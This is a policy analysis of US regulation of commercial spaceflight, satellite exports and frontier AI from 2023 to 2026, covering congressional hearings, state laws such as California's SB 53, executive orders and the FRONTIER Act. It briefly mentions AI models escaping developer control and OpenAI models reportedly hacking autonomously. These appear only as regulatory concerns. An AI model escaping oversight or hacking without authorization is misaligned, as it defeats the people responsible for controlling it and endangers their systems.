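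In July 2026, the FAA proposed to simplify licensing for launches, reentries and spaceports (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*). Five proposed rules followed in October. They would let operators combine three safety analyses in one submission and give them more flexibility to show that an alternative method was equally safe, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*.

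The FAA published three more proposals on November 9 and is taking comments until December 9, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). One concerns spacecraft that fall back to Earth without anyone steering them. Operators cannot abort such a fall, so in practice they must calculate how many casualties each failure would cause. The FAA would let them show instead that the craft would break into pieces small enough that one event would be unlikely to cause several casualties. The agency reasons that the debris would scatter over very large areas, most of them sparsely populated.

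The FAA estimates that each application would take a company about 60 fewer hours of engineering, saving it $5,777, and would save the agency $3,897. With about 40 applications expected over five years, the savings would total at most about $387,000. Savings that small will hardly affect competition with foreign adversaries. The larger test will be the overhaul that officials promised for 2027 in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.

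These proposals mostly change the form of the evidence, which the operator would still have to provide. But a 2026 FAA decision lowered the level of protection itself. As launches became more frequent, the agency dropped its rolling limit on the danger that falling debris posed to aircraft, according to Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*.

### Satellites and the opposite lesson

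China has also given Congress a reason to tighten controls on the space industry. In the 1990s American manufacturers launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheaper. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral crashed, and engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, took part in a review of the failure. The same year, President Clinton finished moving commercial communications satellites from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of dual-use goods.

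In June 1998 the House created a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether such dealings had helped China's military. Before the committee reached its conclusions, Congress passed the defense authorization act for 1999, which became law in October 1998 and ordered satellites back onto the Munitions List from March 1999. The committee's public report, released in May 1999, concluded that Loral and Hughes had passed on information that could improve Chinese rockets and missiles.

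The evidence concerned a few dealings with China, but the law covered satellites sold to any country, including allies. An exporter again needed a license from the State Department, which could refuse one as freely as it once could for encryption, without anyone having to show that the particular sale was dangerous. Congress had also written the classification into a statute, so a president who thought a type of satellite harmless could not move it back, and manufacturers who wanted the old rules had to persuade Congress to pass another law.

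They did so largely with evidence of lost sales. American companies' share of the world market fell after 1999, while a European manufacturer sold satellites without American parts, which buyers could launch from China free of American controls. The controls were probably not the only cause, because demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecommunications boom ended and European firms were improving anyway. Still, the European satellites were concrete evidence of foreign competition, as foreign encryption programs had been in the 1990s.

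In 2009 Congress asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of removing satellites from the Munitions List. The departments reported in 2012 that most communications satellites could move to the Commerce Department's list without harming national security. Congress then used the defense authorization act for 2013 to repeal the 1998 requirement that satellites stay on the Munitions List. The act kept a ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there. Lost market share had led Congress to reopen the question, but the act still required the president to determine that moving any satellites was in the interest of national security, and to report to Congress, before moving them.

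The table applies the five questions to the two launch regimes and to satellite exports while the 1998 law was in force.

| Question | Launches: the public | Launches: people on board, until 2028 | Satellite exports, 1999 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No launch without a license | The flight may go ahead if passengers give informed consent | No export without a license |
| Who brings evidence | The operator | The FAA | The exporter |
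| How strong | Expected casualties of 0.0001 or fewer, plus limits on individual risk and on accidents with many victims | A serious or fatal injury, or an event with a high risk of one, on a licensed or permitted commercial flight | No fixed standard; officials could refuse on broad grounds |
| Who judges | The FAA | The FAA, if it chooses to write a rule | The State Department |
| How long it lasts | For the term of the license, with updates as the vehicle changes | Until January 1, 2028, unless Congress extends it again | Until Congress changed the law |

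In 2014 the State and Commerce departments moved most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's export control list. Exporters still needed a license or an exemption, but the Commerce Department now decided most cases and could treat sales to allies differently from sales to hostile states. Exports to China remained prohibited, whatever an exporter could prove about a particular satellite.

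## American AI bills and hearings, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, members of Congress proposed regulating AI with two models that Congress had already used for spaceflight. One required a company to get a license before proceeding, and the other barred regulators from acting for a set number of years. Congress enacted neither for AI. States passed their own AI laws, and the debate in Washington turned to how to block those laws.

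### Two hearings

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, what Congress should do. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Much as in drug approval, a model would have to pass set tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results.

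Altman said little about how strong the evidence should be. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him for a threshold, Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he would rather base it on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents. He said the models of 2023 did not need the scheme, which he meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence.

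Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, wanted the duty to apply sooner. He said a company should have to make a safety case showing that the benefits outweigh the harms before releasing a system to something like 100 million people. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the idea to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license.

Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted strict rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, but no new agency. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. A lawsuit normally puts the burden of proof on the injured person and comes only after the injury, though the threat of one may make a company careful beforehand.

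Speakers at the hearing cited rivalry with China as a reason to limit regulation, but none treated it as a reason to have no regulation. When asked about the dangers of an agency, the first one Altman named was that it could slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, opposed a six-month pause in training larger models because adversaries were moving ahead, but he still wanted companies to test their systems and disclose the risks. Marcus suggested keeping up with foreign rivals in research but holding back mass release until someone has reviewed the product.

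Two years later, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses were technology executives, and none was an independent critic like Marcus. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if America created a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

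The wording of the question weakens this as evidence of a reversal. Cruz had already described the system as heavy-handed and European, and most of Altman's explanation was about other things, such as limits on training data and the difficulty of building data centers. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said no. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that rules should depend on risk. But he did not propose the license again, and he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

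His main example of the harm was Europe, where a long process before release delayed OpenAI's new products. The delay was a real loss to European users, but it is weaker evidence about the race, because OpenAI could sell the same products everywhere else in the meantime. Companies were also already vetting their models before release. In 2023 Altman had told senators that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it, about as long as Chinese officials held up Baidu's chatbot. In 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described a board through which Microsoft and OpenAI jointly decided whether a model was safe to deploy. The senators and witnesses therefore disagreed less about whether to vet models than about whether anyone outside the company should judge the results.

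Cruz objected to measures much milder than licensing. He called standards a "code word" for regulation and attacked audits, risk assessments and official guidance. According to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he now appeared to oppose bills his own committee had approved the year before, including one to have federal scientists develop AI standards.

He supported his case with two inaccurate historical claims. He said that legislators had "overwhelmingly defeated" California's safety bill, SB 1047, but they had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. He also cited a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes from 1998, but it originally lasted three years, and Congress kept renewing it until making it permanent in 2016. Congress has similarly kept extending the limit on passenger safety rules for spaceflight.

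Some witnesses used the competitiveness argument to support standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to set standards. Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, while Altman said that standards were unnecessary but could help. Intrator thought a shared vocabulary would speed up development. Smith told Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that a country that does nothing cannot influence other countries' rules. He said most large American companies follow Europe's privacy law because America never passed a national one.

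Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to waiting for problems to emerge, arguing that biased software was already affecting people's mortgages and job applications. He wanted companies to check for discrimination before deploying a system. No one at the hearing still advocated licensing, and Schatz said he knew of nobody, even among Democrats, proposing European-style approval.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said America's lead over China had shrunk to about six months while states such as California and Texas were considering burdensome laws. Altman agreed that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down. Cruz ended by asking the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states, the term that supporters of the spaceflight limit use. Altman was not sure what it meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Smith wanted the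 federal government to lead, including on reviews before release.

### The ten-year moratorium

Two weeks later, on May 22, the House passed the learning period as part of President Trump's budget bill. The vote was 215 to 214 (Sullivan 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The clause, as quoted by Hung (2026), forbade any state or local government to "enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The last category included much ordinary software, such as programs that screen job applicants. The bill exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology.

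Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, gave Fortune (2025) the usual argument for the federal moratorium on state AI laws, which is that AI crosses state borders, so the country cannot have a patchwork of fifty states' rules. Tene, in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, counted more than 1,000 state bills that the moratorium would have stopped. The patchwork argument does not depend on competition with China, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive even if China had no AI industry. It also supports a single national rule, which the moratorium did not include.

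The moratorium went further than reversing the burden of proof. The FAA may restrict a spacecraft design after it has badly hurt someone, but under the House text, no injury would have allowed a state to act. Even with solid evidence that a type of chatbot was driving teenagers to suicide, a state could not have enforced a law aimed at such chatbots until 2035. Only Congress could have responded sooner, by passing a new law.

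Senate budget rules require each provision to concern federal money, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. His supporters and opponents disagreed about how much money was at stake. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* described the condition as tied to $500 million of new funds. Cantwell said it put the whole $42 billion program at risk, which would have made the condition very hard for a state to refuse.

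Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate text would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed on a shorter version, which Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes as a five-year pause with exemptions for certain state laws. The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a state might still have had to defend a child safety law in court. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

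The 99-1 vote overstates the opposition to the measure, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed it.

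Opponents of the moratorium mostly did not address the argument about China. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), Republican dissenters said the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe states' rights. The Spokesman-Review's *Senate removes state AI regulation ban opposed by Sen. Maria Cantwell* reported that Cantwell and Washington State's attorney general defended existing laws, including one against distributing fabricated sexual images of people without their consent. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release about Cantwell's amendment. In the release, Cantwell promised a federal framework that "accelerates U.S.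 leadership in AI" while protecting consumers.

The moratorium on state AI laws failed mainly because it would have blocked existing laws that protected identifiable people, which governors and attorneys general wanted to keep enforcing. The rules for frontier models that some states were drafting played little part. House support was also weaker than it looked. The bill passed the House by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium clause and would have voted no if she had.

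### Waivers for AI companies

Cruz had promised at the May hearing to introduce a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules, and said it would help "beat China". He introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, lists it as the first bill in his plan for American leadership in AI.

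The bill would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule that stands in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the expected benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers' money, and how it would reduce those risks. The office would pass the request to the agency that wrote the rule, which would have 90 days to answer, with a possible extension. An agency that refused would have to explain why in writing, and the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency. If the agency did not answer, the office would presume it had no objection.

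Under Cruz's bill, the burden of production would start with the company, as in drug approval, but the company would win automatically if the agency lacked the staff or time to respond. An agency's silence also lets a drug company begin human trials, though it does not let a rocket company launch. In drug trials, however, the agency is responsible for safety and keeps the final decision, whereas under the bill an office whose job is to promote science and technology would judge the appeal.

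A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. Companies would have to report harmful incidents, so the government would at least learn something from each waiver. Supporters could reasonably argue that waivers are a better way to identify needless rules than abolishing rules in advance. The weakness is that a busy agency's failure to reply is not evidence that a product is safe. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

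### The right to compute

In April 2025 Montana adopted the Right to Compute Act, which puts the burden of proof on the government more plainly than any of the other laws. It protects people's ability to own and use computing resources, including AI software, for lawful purposes. Any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The act defines this as an interest of the highest order that no less restrictive measure could achieve. American courts apply a similar test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and governments usually fail it.

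Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, a state agency that wanted to license powerful models would have to show that licensing was necessary and that testing or disclosure would not be enough. The agency would probably fail, because the evidence about future models is thin. The act does list some purposes that count as compelling, such as protecting people from harmful deepfakes and addressing nuisances caused by data centers. It also requires anyone who puts an AI system in control of critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

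The act rests on rights to property and free expression, so the case for it does not depend on a foreign rival. Its practical effect is limited. It is an ordinary statute that a later legislature could override with a narrower AI law, so it mainly restrains agencies and local governments. But the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has offered a version to other states, including some with many more AI companies.

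### The December 2025 order

After another attempt to pass a moratorium failed in the autumn, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that companies could not win it under cumbersome regulation. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

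A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems and California's law on frontier models stayed valid, and the Justice Department had to persuade a judge to block them. The side challenging a statute normally has to show that it is unconstitutional. One ground the order suggested, interference with interstate commerce, is hard to establish. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

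Free speech claims are more promising for the challengers, because a state has to justify a law that restricts speech for its content. Trump directed officials to look especially for laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. If judges accept that description, the burden of proof moves to the state, as it did to the federal government in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case. Courts are usually more lenient about laws that make a seller disclose plain facts.

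In late December xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also sued over a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's discrimination law, partly on free speech grounds. The Justice Department joined that case and argued that the law was discriminatory because it required companies to avoid unequal results but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before any court had decided whether it was valid.

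None of these legal claims requires proof that a state law helps China. The race with China appears in the order's statement of purpose, which no one has to defend in court. The order's more immediate effect was on the political burden, since a governor considering an AI law now had to explain why it was worth a lawsuit and the possible loss of federal money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding the state ones. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety and on the states' own use of AI, which answered some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. The following June, two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, published their own draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026).

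The table applies the five questions to the four measures.

| Question | Moratorium, House text | SANDBOX bill | Montana's act | December 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | States may not enforce AI laws | The federal rule applies, but silence from the agency counts as consent to a waiver | People may use computing resources for any lawful purpose | State laws stay in force until a court blocks them |
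| Who brings evidence | Nobody; no evidence would lift the ban | The company to apply, the agency to refuse | The government | The Justice Department or a company that sues |
| How strong | Does not arise | A weighing of benefits and risks | Demonstrably necessary for a compelling interest | The usual constitutional tests, which are harder on the state if a law restricts speech |
| Who judges | Courts, on which laws the ban covers | The agency, then the White House | Montana's courts | Federal courts; the Commerce Department lists onerous laws |
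| How long it lasts | Ten years | Two years, renewable up to ten | Until the legislature changes it | Until a president revokes it |

### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first American bill, state or federal, to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models.

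Under the early text, a developer had to determine, before training a very large model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous ability, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The developer also had to allow a margin for error and for changes that others might later make to the model, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

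A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely and test it after training. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The determination therefore exempted developers from further duties, and critics who called the bill a ban on large models overstated its effect.

The exemption would still have been of little use for the most advanced models. A developer could have earned it by showing that a new model would be no more capable than one already known to lack hazardous abilities, but the most advanced model could not, by definition, meet that condition. Otherwise, the developer had to show directly that the new model lacked hazardous abilities, and there was no accepted test for that.

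Wiener dropped the determination during the summer. The version the legislature passed in August required developers to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to hire outside auditors. The attorney general could generally seek penalties only once harm had occurred or was imminent, which moved the bill somewhat closer to the spaceflight rule for passengers. Opponents still objected to the liability, to the shutdown requirement and its effect on models anyone can download, and to a provision requiring cloud computing companies to monitor their customers.

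Much of the lobbying against the bill was about competition. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz warned about China, and OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models according to their size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and said the bill might curtail innovation, but he did not mention China or predict that companies would leave.

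Newsom also rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe before acting. He asked for a law based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. That puts a burden on a rule's supporters, but his reason was that they had chosen the wrong target. Competition may have influenced him more than he wrote, since a governor has good reason to avoid appealing to local industry in a safety decision. The message alone is not enough to show whether it did.

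Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The act's findings begin by stating that California leads the world in AI innovation and research. They mention no foreign rival, and they treat the state's lead as a reason to regulate carefully, whereas Cruz had used America's lead as a reason to hold back on regulation.

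SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers that train models above a set amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

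California lawmakers softened SB 53 before passing it. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a July 2025 draft that would have required companies to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. The final act instead requires companies to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. New York's legislature had gone further in June 2025, voting to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but the governor insisted on changes that brought the final law much closer to California's.

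| Question | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Release waits if an unreasonable risk remains | Release waits if an unreasonable risk remains | Release goes ahead once the developer has published its documents |
| Who brings evidence | The developer | The developer and its auditor; the attorney general in a lawsuit | The developer must publish; the attorney general must prove a violation |
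| How strong | Reasonably exclude hazardous abilities to be exempt | Reasonable care | No required level of safety; the developer must follow its own framework and not mislead the public |
| Who judges | The developer, under penalty of perjury, then the courts | The developer, then the courts | The developer, then the courts |
| How long it lasts | For that model, with yearly certification | For that model, with yearly review | Until the next model; yearly review of the framework |

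SB 53 puts a burden of production on developers without making them prove that a model is safe. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the act passed, AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad and late ones may leave people exposed, so California makes companies generate evidence that later laws can use. Illinois has adopted a similar approach. At least one of the report's many contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is not disinterested, because he led the expert group that proposed California's approach and has since joined Anthropic.

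Even so, according to the report, California has yet to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The report also recommends that the state do more to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and that it build up its own capacity to test their claims, since their evidence otherwise goes largely unchecked.

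An early dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to prove what OpenAI had promised in a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

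## American AI policy in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that could find security flaws in much of the world's software. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026).

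The Trump administration had treated safety rules mainly as an obstacle to staying ahead of China, but by early May White House staff were negotiating with the leading AI companies over government reviews of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

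Mythos complicated the argument from rivalry with China, because an American company had built such a model first and American banks were still exposed. The rivalry was also a reason to review models. If Chinese developers were about seven months behind, software makers had very roughly that long to fix the flaws before attackers could get a comparable tool without Anthropic's permission.

### The order that Trump cancelled

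On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly raised a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

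The draft order would have made model reviews voluntary. A developer could ask the government whether its model had advanced hacking abilities and, if so, could give officials access for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners. A clause stated that the section on model reviews did not authorize licensing. Sacks and the other opponents therefore objected mostly to how later officials might use the order. Although the order would not have required companies to prove anything, the argument about competition with China was enough to delay it for 12 days.

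Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that a 90-day review would put participating companies at a real disadvantage, because they would release their models later than companies that did not take part. American companies compete with one another, so this disadvantage would exist even without competition from China. Frazier and Rozenshtein also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time if reviews took 90 days, and two if they took 30.

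The president's supporters disagreed about the order. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in the movement urged him to make testing mandatory. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

### The order that Trump signed

Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, without a ceremony. The most visible change was to the length of the review, which he cut from 90 days to 30. The order kept the clause on licensing. Opponents had won a faster review, but companies could already refuse it, and the legal burden of proof had not changed. The argument about China probably explains much of the cut, since Trump gave it as his reason for cancelling the ceremony. But one source also said that he "just hates regulation", and officials may have wanted more companies to volunteer.

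If a review delayed every release by its full length, the United States would keep an average lead of about six months under 30-day reviews, compared with four under 90-day reviews. The actual delay would be shorter if officials tested a model while its developer was still doing its own checks. It would be close to zero for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding from the public anyway.

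Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a company may release its model by default. The government tests models that companies volunteer. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as a "covered frontier model" using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. There is no standard that a model must meet before release, and nobody decides whether a covered model is safe enough. The arrangement lasts until a president changes it.

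Under the order, the 30-day period runs before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports described it as a review before public release, which could come much later. The period is meant to give the government, and then the operators of critical infrastructure, a head start in fixing their systems. Officials could want that head start even if they do not believe the model is unsafe.

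The licensing clause in Trump's order provides only that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. It does not forbid licensing under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that disliked the NSA's decision about its model could not sue under the order. The NSA had similar discretion over encryption exports in the 1990s, but those licenses were compulsory.

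Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and doubted that the reviews would remain voluntary. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order as a whole but thought that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government punish companies it was fighting. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

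Thierer and Londoño had reason to worry. On the day the order was signed, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The order gives officials no power to restrict a model, but by late July Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was citing White House clampdowns on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, officials would get access through back channels on terms that they set case by case. A company dealing with officials this way bears the practical burden of satisfying the White House, without a set standard or a judge to appeal to.

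### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

Two days after the signing, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model by the time they released it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that these duties closely resembled those in existing state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that government-licensed auditors would also have checked developers, and that each violation would have cost up to $1 million.

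In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ten-year moratorium that failed in 2025 included no such exchange.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stronger version of the June draft, on July 23. That same week, the public learned that OpenAI models had carried out a hack autonomously, and Lieu introduced a bill for an AI "kill switch". The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one that a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It would also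 bar states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits or incident reports.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so. For a very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed organization must also assess whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

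To count as "good enough," the developer's precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model acting in certain ways, such as helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

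A developer might be able to use the argument about China to pass this test. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 3 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected harm would be $30 billion, so it would fail. If the developer could count keeping the United States ahead as a $15 billion benefit, total benefits would rise to $35 billion and the model would pass. The definition does not specify what counts as a benefit, so the assessors or the Commerce Department would have to decide whether a national lead does.

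Another clause raises an issue similar to the old dispute over foreign availability. The bill excludes harm from information that the public can already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not use this exception by showing that a Chinese model gives the same answer. The developer might still argue that a model anyone can download makes the information public, because the bill counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available".

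Assessors also bear a burden of proof. If an assessor approves a model that turns out to have inadequate precautions, the Commerce Department must revoke the assessor's license unless the assessor shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to be strict even though the companies they judge are likely to be their main source of work. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. They could therefore shrink the law's coverage as training became more expensive, but could not extend it if small models became dangerous, which had been one of Governor Newsom's worries about SB 1047.

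The July bill places duties on companies but does not require them to get government approval to deploy a model. A developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether to deploy, so the decision stays with the company unless the government steps in. The emergency power seems to be aimed at an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The government would have to act on its own initiative to use it.

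Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision would still set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

Several narrower bills deal only with gathering evidence. A bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to report dangerous activity by their models within seven days, and the Commerce Department to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI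 systems can develop their successors, with the government doing much of that work itself.

### Who would have to go to court

In separate negotiations in September, senators considered a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported this, citing a Reuters story. A duty of care normally leaves the burden of proof with whoever accuses the company of carelessness, as California's SB 1047 did in its final form. The power to block models would let the government act before anyone was hurt.

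Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Hawley had changed his position considerably since the 2023 hearing with Sam Altman, where he preferred lawsuits to a new agency. The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models and require developers to submit to the testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

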